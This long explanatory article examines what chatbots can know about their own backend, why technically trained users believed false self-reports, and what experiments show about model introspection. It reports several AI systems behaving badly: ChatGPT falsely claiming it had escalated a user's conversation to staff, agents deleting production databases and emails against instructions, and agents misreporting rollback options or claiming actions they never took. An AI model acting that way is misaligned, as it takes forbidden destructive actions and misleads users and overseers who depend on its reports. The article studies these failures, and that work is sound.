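# Why Technical Experts Believe What AI Models Say About Their Own Workings

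## What a model can know about the system it runs in

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often make statements about themselves. Users ask which model is answering, whether anyone will review the conversation, or why the last answer came out as it did, and the chatbot replies in the same fluent prose it uses for everything else. A *self-report* is a statement by a model about itself, the system it runs in, or what it has done. Many self-reports are accurate. Others concern things the model cannot observe, and professional software developers sometimes believe those too.

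A chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes a continuation, one fragment (a *token*) at a time. The model is surrounded by a lot of more ordinary software, called the *backend*, which the user cannot see. Users often ask about the backend, but the model writes the answer. Saying that a model "knows" a fact about the backend means only that the fact has some way to get into the text the model produces.

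### One message, start to finish

Some AI products use a *router*, a component that decides which model answers a given message. OpenAI put one at the front of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and its workings were opaque even to specialists. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose lab studies model routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he could not confirm it. The Decoder reported that by March 2026 automatic switching was a setting users turned on themselves. In company workspaces, OpenAI lets an administrator redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, and this arrangement does not require anyone to tell the employee or the model.

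The chosen model then reads its *context window*, which is all the text available to it while it writes the reply. This usually starts with the *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the company, followed by the conversation so far and any files. If the reply needs a web search or a change to a document, the model writes a request, other software (a *tool*) carries it out, and the result comes back into the context window as more text.

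Separate programs called classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including memory, search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The suspicious file could therefore trip a check even if the user typed nothing objectionable. Some flagged requests go to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications of the newest Fable model, cybersecurity queries fall back to Opus 4.8 and biology queries to Opus 5. In voice products the checks have to work while the model is talking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a system that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call.

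Finally, conversations can be processed, logged and reviewed without any of this information reaching the model. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's server cuts overlapping speech into separate messages, then keeps a provisional version for the screen and a final transcript for logging. OpenAI (2025) combines automated detection with human review to find harmful material, and Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Before launching its new voice system, OpenAI ran a silent test in which a share of real conversations went to both the old system and the new one, but users heard only the old one. A user could reasonably have asked the old system whether a second model was processing the call, but it would have had no evident way of answering.

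### The routes by which a fact can reach the answer

There are five candidates, and the last is uncertain.

- *Training data*, the text from which the model first learned. It holds general knowledge of how chatbots work and a lot about older models, but it stops at a cutoff date. When US export controls took two Claude models offline in June 2026, Anthropic later wrote the episode into a system prompt. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks these prompts, quoted the passage: Claude "knows about them only from this notice".
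- *Later training*, in which the company adjusts the model's behaviour. This can instil a name or a privacy policy. It cannot supply what the backend did with a message five minutes ago.
- *Text in the context window*, above all the system prompt.
- *Tool results*. These also arrive as text, but they can carry live facts, such as the contents of a log, provided that somebody has built a tool to fetch them.
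- *Internal states*, perhaps. A model that reports an internal state by means that depend on that state, and not by plausible guessing, is capable of *introspection*, which researchers have tried to test by experiment.

A model with none of these routes to a fact still answers questions about it, because it generates plausible continuations. A fluent account of causes or events, produced without access to them, is a *confabulation*, even if it happens to be true. A fact that does reach the model by one of these routes can be out of date by the time it arrives.

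### What companies put in front of the model

A model's identity should be easy for it to know, since the company can write it down. The prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), an English text on a Russian-language documentation page, gives the model's name, its place in the product range and the end of January 2026 as its reliable knowledge cutoff. It also includes a note that earlier messages naming a different model may be accurate, because users can switch models mid-conversation. With this prompt in its context, a model can correctly answer "which model are you?"

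The same prompt gives the model a little information about oversight. Anthropic may add warnings to the conversation when a classifier fires, and the prompt lists the current warnings by name, including one for cybersecurity and one for ethics. The model may therefore learn that a particular check was triggered, but the prompt doesn't indicate whether a person will read the chat. The model also has instructions to treat tagged text in a user's message with caution, because the user could have typed it.

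OpenAI at one point relied on ChatGPT to tell users which model was answering them. In September 2025 it began testing a safety router that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked", wrote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The Decoder reported that the switch became obvious only when users asked. But a system prompt dated 27 September 2025, which Zei33 posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, instructs the model to answer "GPT-5" and to stick to that answer if the user argues. The text is unofficial, as is a similar one that Dataconomy covered. If it is genuine and every variant received it, then the ordinary model and the special safety model that users had spotted would both have answered "GPT-5", which is true but would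 not have told users which of the two was active. Turley's statement could still have been correct if OpenAI gave each model its own prompt, but outsiders had no way to determine whether it did.

Published prompts are incomplete, too. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations. He asked the model about the tool. The reply set out detailed rules and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the software adds depending on which features are on. Willison concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial portions unpublished. He was probably right, since a model generally needs a description of a tool in its context in order to use it, so a route exists. Still, his evidence for those particular blocks was a self-report, and only Anthropic could compare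 it with the real text. (Willison's trust had limits. He had an OpenAI model summarise changes to the Claude prompts, because he did not trust Claude to summarise its own.)

### Four kinds of self-report

A model can correctly state *which model or backend is in use* if that information was in its system prompt or later training. The operator can check such claims against its records, and users can sometimes check them too. The Decoder noted that in 2025 ChatGPT began showing which model wrote an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that Claude displays a notice and a label after a fallback to another model, and *Refusals and fallback* describes a code that gives developers the policy area behind a refusal. These signals come from the backend, so they do not depend on what the model writes.

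Companies choose what information to give a model about the system it runs in. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, one safeguard altered answers, without notice, to some requests flagged as possible attempts to copy or build advanced models. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that Anthropic put the affected share at roughly 0.03% of traffic, and that it apologised within days and made the intervention visible. AI researchers, the people most likely to encounter the safeguard, objected that a degraded answer could be mistaken for an ordinary model failure. Asking Fable 5 about the safeguard would have helped only if Anthropic had given the model that information.

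*Oversight claims* are self-reports about monitoring, flagging, logging or human review. Some describe general policy, while others describe specific events. "Conversations may be reviewed" is a policy statement that can come from training or a system prompt, and anyone can check it against the company's published terms. "This conversation has been flagged" describes an event, so the model needs a live signal to support it, such as a classifier warning in the context or a tool that reads the review queue. Without such a signal, the claim is a guess, and chatbots have falsely announced that they had escalated a conversation to staff. Users can check very little about these events. A fallback notice or an abruptly ended call shows that some automated system acted, but only the operator can establish whether a person opened the transcript.

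Even the operator has no simple record of a model's *reasons for an answer*. If the model wrote out intermediate reasoning before it answered, and that text is still in the context, a later explanation can draw on it. Otherwise the explanation must rest on internal states, or on nothing. As a model generates each token, it uses stored intermediate results from earlier tokens in the context, so traces of the computation behind an answer can persist when the user asks "why?". The reply may not use those traces, however, since training can reward an explanation for reading well even if it doesn't match the computation.

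The backend can also cut off this route without anyone noticing. Uberti and Malkani write that when a voice conversation grows too long, the system condenses the earlier text, discards the stored intermediate results that went with it, and moves the call to a fresh copy of the model while the old copy keeps talking. From then on, the model works from a summary when it explains an early answer. Switching models can even leave one model explaining another's answer. After a fallback on Claude, for example, an Opus model may write the answer, and the user may then switch back to Fable and ask for the reasons.

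Anthropic blocks attempts to make Opus 5 and 5.5 repeat their internal reasoning verbatim, to stop others from copying the models. It still allows questions like "why did you do that?", so users get the model's explanation but not the written reasoning that might have helped them check it.

*Past actions*, such as sending an email or running tests, are the easiest for a model to report accurately. Tool results in the context can support the report, and anyone with access to the inbox or the test server can check it. Reports are less reliable when the result has dropped out of the context or the model never called the tool. The assistant's earlier statements are also past actions of a sort, but in voice products the record of them may not be exact. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* cautions that transcripts "are not verbatim records".

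### The ChatGPT Voice example

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen" (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*). The assistant said that its underlying model was GPT-6 and that this was "pretty much" the smartest model around. It then spelled the word correctly but counted three e's instead of four, and it repeated the wrong count after several corrections. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that voice mode was running on GPT-Live-1, an older model that could delegate to more powerful ones but had not done so in this case.

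The word "older" needs explaining, because GPT-Live-1 had been out for about two months. Gizmodo reported that Husk had asked it the same question at its launch and got "two". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), published on 8 July, describes a system deliberately divided between models. One model listens and speaks at the same time, and it can pass questions that need search or deeper reasoning to a frontier model, at first GPT-5.5, and bring back the result. On 10 September, three days before the video, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as a model that developers could have GPT-Live-1 delegate to. That month OpenAI also gave Voice users the model menu from text chat but still counted their usage in hours of GPT-Live, so a user could choose one model by name and hear another speak.

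The voice model is unlikely to have learned the name "GPT-6" from its original training data, because it was released in July, when the newest partner was GPT-5.5. The name could have come from later training, from a system prompt that named the background model, or from Husk's own question. If it came from a system prompt, the reply was partly right, since GPT-6 was part of the system but was not the model doing the counting. The voice model was better placed to know whether it had delegated the task, because it starts any delegation itself and the result comes back into the conversation. It could have truthfully said "I haven't passed this on to anything," but its claim to be GPT-6 obscured that fact. Husk could not check which model was answering or whether it had delegated, and the correction came from an employee of the company that ran the system.

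The reverse case arose in April 2026, when Willison (2026) pointed out that many people did not realise how weak the voice mode of the time was. As evidence, he noted that it gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024 when asked, which marked it as a model from the era of GPT-4o. This was also a self-report. It was a sensible clue because companies commonly write the cutoff into the prompt, but it was only as reliable as that prompt. By November 2026 Voice had moved to GPT-Live-1.1, so any model name fixed in an old prompt or in training would again have been wrong.

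### Terms for the human side

Research on why people accept what AI models say about their own workings borrows much of its vocabulary from older work on cockpits, clinics and control rooms. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. *Overreliance* occurs when a person accepts output that is wrong. An *authority cue* is a feature, such as confident wording, numbers or citations, that makes a statement seem reliable whether or not it is. The phrase "pretty much the smartest model" is a crude example. *Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits, such as memory, intention or self-knowledge, to something that is not human. It matters here because people can usually remember something of what they did a minute ago, and it is natural to assume that a chatbot can too.

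"Expert" can mean a *technical expert*, who has professional knowledge of software or AI, or a *domain expert*, who has professional knowledge of the task on which the AI gives advice, as a physician does with a diagnosis. Any comparison between the two groups has to account for what each can check. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading can look at the scan again. A software engineer who reads that a conversation has gone to human review may understand how such a system would work but have no evidence to check the claim against.

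## Cases in which technically trained people believed a model's account

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher. In 2025, after leaving, he read a long set of chat logs in which ChatGPT kept assuring a user that it had escalated their conversation to OpenAI's staff. Adler knew the product well enough to recognise that it had no such ability. But he told Fortune (2025) that the claims were so adamant he wondered whether OpenAI had added one since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

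Adler's case is among the closest published examples of an AI specialist believing a model's claim about oversight, and he only half believed it. Of the other people in the table below, only Summer Yue had also worked professionally on AI safety. Most of the rest are technical in a looser sense, in that some had written code and some had run or funded software companies. Allan Brooks, the user whose logs Adler read, had no technical training and is included for comparison.

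| Person | Background | The model's claim | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Adler | Former OpenAI safety researcher | It had escalated another user's conversation to OpenAI's staff | OpenAI told him that ChatGPT had no such function |
| Allan Brooks | Recruiter | It had escalated his conversation | OpenAI's answer to Adler |
| Paul Hebert | About 30 years in technology | He was under surveillance and in danger | He wrote to OpenAI, heard nothing for over a month, and now calls the claim a hallucination |
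| Jason Lemkin | Software investor | Nobody could restore the database it had deleted | He ran the rollback and it worked |
| Jer Crane | Founder of PocketOS, a software company | It had broken a list of safety rules | The deletion was real, but nobody can check the agent's reasons |
| Summer Yue | Director of alignment at Meta | It remembered her instruction to ask first | Nothing so far; she believed the agent had lost the instruction |
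| Chad Nicholls | Background in coding | He was teaching it empathy | His own tests failed, and he later saw Brooks's story on television |
| Geoff Lewis | Venture capitalist | It held sealed records of a hidden system | Readers recognised the format from online fiction |

### Asking the chatbot for proof

Brooks, who lives in Ontario, spent about three weeks in 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had worked out a new kind of mathematics. It turned out to mix real mathematics with nonsense. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that ChatGPT encouraged him to warn government agencies about the discovery, then told him those agencies were watching him. Brooks is now suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he used ChatGPT as an ordinary work tool for nearly two years before things changed without warning.

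Brooks tried to use ChatGPT itself to report to OpenAI what had happened, and it gave him a false account of how his report was being handled. It said it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, Futurism recounts, ChatGPT answered that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical alert inside OpenAI's systems. In other replies, which Winsome Marketing describes, it claimed to have submitted several critical flags and promised that people would review the session as a high-severity incident.

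Brooks sensibly asked for proof, but he had to ask the same model that had made the claim. A model can easily invent an alert, and an alert looks like stronger evidence than a bare promise. Brooks had escaped the mathematical delusion by consulting a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, which worked because Gemini could judge the mathematics from the text he gave it. Neither Gemini nor Brooks had access to OpenAI's review queue, so Gemini could not have checked the escalation claim.

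Because of his expertise, Adler strongly doubted the claim at first and knew whom to ask, but he couldn't rule it out on that basis alone. Companies keep adding tools to chatbots, and a reporting tool would not be hard to build, so a former employee could reasonably wonder whether his knowledge was out of date. Adler told an interviewer that he had tried to put himself in the position of someone without his years at an AI company. In an analysis published on his Substack in October 2025, he urged companies to stop misleading users about what their chatbots can do and called the false promises to Brooks one of the most painful parts of the logs to read.

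Paul Hebert also turned to OpenAI, with less success. Hebert is a semi-retired technology worker with 30 years in the industry, according to *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm* (2025), a press release from AI Recovery Collective, the group he founded. He used ChatGPT for weeks, often for several hours at a time. Grater and Haworth write in *When AI Chatbots Convince You You're Being Watched* that it eventually convinced him that he was under surveillance, that his life was at risk and that he needed to warn his family. According to the podcast FT Tech Tonic, he feared surveillance by OpenAI itself.

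Hebert says OpenAI did not answer his crisis reports for more than a month. He says on another podcast, *A Disturbing AI Story Big Tech Never Wants You to Hear*, that he would have been fine if the company had answered his first message with "this is a hallucination and you're physically safe". That is a guess, and the public account of his case is largely his own. Still, the model's claim resembled something true, because OpenAI does have people review some conversations, and only OpenAI could have told Hebert whether his was one of them.

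### Agents that explained their own mistakes

An AI agent acts on real systems, so its mistakes usually leave evidence that people can inspect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in business software, spent nine days building an app by giving instructions to an agent from Replit, a software development platform. This way of working, in which a person describes what they want and barely reviews the code, is called *vibe coding*. The agent deleted the app's live database despite an instruction to freeze all changes.

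Lemkin then looked into recovering the database. "Replit assured me its built-in rollback did not support database rollbacks," he wrote in a post that LatestLY quotes, and the agent added that it had destroyed every version of the database. He ran the rollback and it worked, so his belief, if he fully held it, was short-lived. The claim was also unusually easy to check. The Stack quotes a description of the feature, according to which a rollback includes "any database changes and AI conversation context".

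Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A user can't distinguish these from the outside. If the agent's context didn't describe the rollback feature, its claim that recovery was impossible was a confabulation.

Lemkin then asked the agent why it had behaved as it did, and it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. He had just caught the agent in a false statement about the rollback feature, which he could test by using it, but he had no similar way to test what it said about its motives. He publicly asked why Replit had "lied", which implies that the agent knew the truth, although he put the word in quotation marks.

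Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered with changes to the software around the agent: automatic separation of development data from live data, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these safeguards depends on the agent describing itself accurately. (Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, credits Replit.)

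Jer Crane's case began similarly in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of his company, PocketOS, along with its most recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to Railway, which hosted the data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, Crane told founders, engineering leaders and reporters that when asked to explain itself, the agent had produced a "written confession" listing the safety rules it had violated.

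Some statements in the confession are much more reliable than others. Railway's records can confirm the deletion, and anybody with the agent's instructions can confirm that the rules existed. But a model with its rules and a record of the disaster in its context can easily list the rules that were broken, whether or not they played any part in the earlier decision. The list is therefore decent evidence that the agent could read the rules, but poor evidence that it weighed them and went ahead anyway. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, warned readers to take the details "with a grain of salt" because some came from the chatbot.

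Much of Crane's argument does not depend on the confession. He was mainly complaining about the two vendors, and the agent had used an access token that his company had not realised would allow such a deletion. An engineer can check the token's permissions directly. PocketOS eventually got its data back.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, studies how AI systems depart from instructions. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. Yue had therefore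 relied mostly on a track record, which is better evidence than an agent's description of itself, but that record came from an inbox much smaller than her real one.

In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggests that the size of the inbox triggered *compaction*, which condenses earlier text when the context window is full. She believed her instruction got lost in the process. Yet when she confronted the agent, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, it apologised and promised that "It won't happen again".

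Yue's explanation and the agent's are hard to reconcile. If compaction removed the instruction, the agent couldn't have remembered it and may have learned of it again from her complaint. If the agent still had the instruction, compaction doesn't explain the deletions. A copy of the agent's context from the moment it began deleting would show whether the instruction was still there, which the agent's own account can't establish. Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but said she still didn't know whether she had missed one. The agent's promise also depends on those files, because unless it saved the new rule in one of them, a later session would start with no trace of the apology.

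### Long conversations about the model itself

Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, had used ChatGPT for years. In the spring of 2025 he asked it for parenting advice, and the conversation turned to his childhood. He told CBS News that after some hours ChatGPT said he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experience, and that he had discovered a new method of training AI. He spent the next six months trying to build a free therapeutic chatbot on that basis, and withdrew from his family.

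A model's learned parameters do not change while it chats, so Nicholls was not training anything in the sense that ChatGPT described. But companies can use conversations in later training, and that April OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT could draw on a user's past conversations, so its replies may well have come to reflect what he had told it. A user with that feature would find it hard to tell whether the chatbot was learning or only remembering.

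Nicholls tested his project, as a programmer should, and it kept failing. He took the failures back to ChatGPT. By his account, he asked over and over, "Are you sure this is real?" and it would answer, "Oh yeah, absolutely." The tests were sound evidence, but he let the model interpret them. He began to doubt it when he saw a television report about Brooks, whose story sounded like his own.

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, posted screenshots of ChatGPT output that looked like classified files, with entry numbers, access levels and notes on containment. He wrote that ChatGPT had recognised a pattern he had spent years mapping, and that the pattern now lived at the root of the model. The files closely resemble stories from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction site whose stories are written as containment reports. A model trained on a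 large part of the internet can imitate that style when asked, or when given a hint. A few posts are not enough to infer anything about Lewis's health. His case is an example of proximity to the industry more than of technical training, since investing in AI companies doesn't require knowing how a model generates text.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer with considerable technical training, came to think in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. People were confiding in a simple program called ELIZA as early as the 1960s.

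Technical knowledge also failed to protect a patient described by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), a 26-year-old medical professional who had worked with language models and understood how they function. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, and while taking a prescribed stimulant, she came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself that she could reach through ChatGPT. The chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She recovered with hospital treatment and relapsed three months later. Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto, spent three weeks in a psychiatric ward after ChatGPT persuaded him that he was living in a simulation, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. Both cases are evidence that people who know the technology can form false beliefs while using it. But neither belief was about routers, logs or review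 queues, so they are weak evidence about whether such people accept a model's claims about its own workings.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Nobody knows how many engineers have read a false claim of this kind and dismissed it. The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have had such experiences, has heard from more than 400 people, according to CBS News, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate, since most people with a similar story will never have contacted the group and most of the 400 are probably not technical experts. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or more than half a million people a week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate wouldn't include Lemkin, Crane and Yue, and it would count people with signs of mania whether or not they believed a model's account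 of its own workings.

Experts who disbelieve a model's account rarely have a reason to publish. One exception is the essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, whose author often writes about the psychology of language models and hears from many people whom ChatGPT has unsettled. The author was struck by the "sheer disparity" between Lewis's fascination with the containment files and their own "automatic immune reaction" to them. So at least one knowledgeable reader dismissed the files almost at sight, and presumably many others did too.

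In the most dramatic cases, the effect of the chatbot's claims is also the hardest to separate from that of illness and exhaustion. Nicholls was often awake until two in the morning and back at his computer by six. The patient described by Pierre and colleagues had been up for a day and a half. Lack of sleep could make a person more credulous, an absorbing conversation could keep them awake, or each could worsen the other, and a single case history can't separate these possibilities. No illness or exhaustion is publicly recorded for Lemkin, Crane or Yue, but their false beliefs were brief or rather mild.

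The sources aren't fully independent, either. Nicholls and Brooks are both members of the Human Line Project, which also supplied chat logs to the main research study of such users. Several people have a stake in how the public understands their story, through a lawsuit, a book or a dispute with a vendor. This affects which stories become public and which parts get emphasised, though it is no reason to think that these people are being untruthful.

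### Counting false claims in chat logs

Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote even when nobody complained, so they can help show how often chatbots misrepresent themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages provided by 19 users who reported psychological harm, or by people close to them. The team used a language model to label every message with a set of 28 codes. One code covers messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its own abilities, for example by implying implausible access, actions or commitments. The labelling model applied this code to 36.7% of chatbot messages, averaged across users, and every user received at least five such messages.

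This number is probably much too high. Human raters checked 14 messages that the labelling model had flagged under this code, and a majority agreed with the label on only five. Scaling the number by that fraction gives about 13%, but the sample is so small that anything from roughly 6% to 22% would be compatible with the check. The code is also broad. The codebook's example of a match comes from a romantic scene in which the chatbot describes physical contact, which is very different from a false claim about a review queue. The team kept only logs with signs of delusion, so even a perfect count would not apply to ordinary users, let alone to experts, whom the study doesn't identify.

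One user in the logs complained to the chatbot about its inconsistent answers on whether it had access to earlier material: "sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't". Moore and colleagues also found that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages that misrepresented the chatbot's abilities. The claims could have kept people talking, or the most engaged users could have prompted more of them.

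In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for false claims of completed actions, and promises the chatbot could not keep, in WildChat, a public collection of about a million everyday conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found few of either, and think this is because few users then asked a chatbot to do anything later. So they assembled 293 requests of that kind, such as setting a reminder or having someone call back, and gave them to newer models. With no tools available, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies. Mostly they promised something they had no means of doing, but in 8.7% of replies they reported an action as already done. The automatic checker flags too many replies, but the failure rate is still 31.5% after the researchers' most cautious correction.

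GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions, and in 5,860 replies across all conditions it never claimed to have completed an action that it had not. It was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. Brooks's experience with the ChatGPT of early 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how often the best models now falsely claim to have escalated an issue. That does not apply to the many products built on small models. When Tang and colleagues gave the small models a tool for saving information, the models still told users in 10.4% of replies that they had saved a preference when they had not used the tool.

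*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines the logs closest to technical work, 11,429 WildChat conversations involving Python. The assistant could not access the web, run code or remember other conversations, and its configuration is public, so the researchers could tell when a user assumed an ability it lacked. They found such an assumption in 450 conversations, about 4%. The most common, in 221 conversations, was that the assistant could read a web page, and in 84 the user expected it to run code. Some of these users may have been experimenting, and the logs are anonymous, so professionals and students are mixed together.

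The assistant often did not correct the mistake. A rough text search found that it said outright that it lacked an ability in about 25% of the conversations about web access and 36% of those about running code. Sometimes it pretended to comply. It told one user that its code had been "tested against another website to ensure functionality", and another that it had set a reminder. In a third conversation, it invented column names for a dataset it could not open, and when the resulting program crashed, it advised the user to check the data.

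People seem to have repeated the mistake more often when the failure was harder to see. Among internet addresses from which someone had asked the assistant to read a web page, 18% did so in more than one conversation. For images and other non-text output, the figure was zero out of 62. A missing picture is obvious, but an invented summary looks real until somebody opens the page. O'Brien and colleagues point out another possibility, that users whose requests failed visibly gave up on the assistant altogether.

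The logs also include a few sceptics, whom news stories miss. One user, playing a chess-like game, asked the assistant to call a random function to choose the rook's moves, and it reported that the function had returned a 3. Several turns later the user asked whether it had really called a function or just made the numbers up. It replied that they were "purely hypothetical examples". The public configuration shows that this admission was correct, but within the chat the user had only the assistant's word for it, as with the earlier claim.

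## Tests of what models can report about themselves

A conversation alone can't show whether a model's statement about itself is true, because a correct report and a confabulation may be worded the same way. Researchers therefore change something inside the model, so that they know the right answer and can count how often the model gives it.

### When a self-report deserves belief

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective.

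- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- *Internality*: that influence runs inside the model. A model that rereads its own odd replies and concludes that something is wrong fails this condition, since any reader could do the same.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the fact about its state before stating it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it answers that it is thinking about love, the push alone may explain the word. Lindsey could test this condition only indirectly.

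Users often don't need a model to introspect in order to trust what it says about itself. A model can correctly call itself a language model because its training included that fact, and the user is right to believe it. The answer only has to depend reliably on the fact. Introspection is needed only when neither training nor the context supplies the fact, as can happen with the reasons behind an answer.

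### Planting a concept and asking about it

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The main test of introspection, *concept injection*, alters these activations.

1. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before the reply begins. They subtract the average activations for many other words. The remainder, a vector *v*, roughly represents bread.
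2. In a new conversation, they tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. They ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Meanwhile they replace the normal activations *h* at one layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. They run the same conversation with nothing added. If the model reports a thought here, that is a false alarm.

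Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports no false alarms in 100 trials for any of the released Claude models. In the successful trials, the model reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Injecting the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make the model answer yes more often.

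The 20% is a best case, and it depended heavily on the explanation in step 2. Lindsey also ran a test that asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injection raised the share of yeses from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Ordinary use is closer to this second test, because nobody has told the model what to look for.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with 500 concepts. At the team's main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections, again with no false alarms. The rate ranged from 97% for trees to zero for monuments. The team also found that certain features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default, and that an injected concept activates earlier features that suppress them. When the researchers reset the "No"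 features to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported an injected thought in roughly 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. Its reports were fluent but unrelated to whether a thought had been injected. In the trained version, at a lower injection strength, removing the learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only to 7.3%. An assistant's denial that it notices anything unusual may therefore be mostly a trained habit.

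Noticing an injection is also easier than identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is off and then make up what it is, much as people do in some classic psychology experiments. At one setting, injection also led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It said yes more often when asked about the injection itself, so a general readiness to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

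Gemma may be an exception in its ability to name injected concepts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B detected and named the injected concept in 34.7% of trials, with three false alarms in 972. A smaller Qwen model reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of them.

### A test that found nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their own computation had just been altered. Some runs had a real alteration, and others were *shams*, in which nothing had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model's yes-or-no answers distinguished real alterations from shams better than chance.

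Ferrara uses two scores, both of which compare the *hit rate* (how often the model answers yes when there was an alteration) with the *false-alarm rate* (how often it answers yes when there wasn't). A raw count of correct detections would be misleading, because a model that always answers yes would detect every alteration, though its answers would not depend on whether there was one.

The first, *d′* ("d-prime"), converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and takes the difference:

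d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Equal rates give zero. A hit rate of 84% with a false-alarm rate of 50% gives a d′ of about 1.

The second is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen sham, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be higher for shams. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so Gemma's 39% hits and zero false alarms correspond to roughly 0.70.

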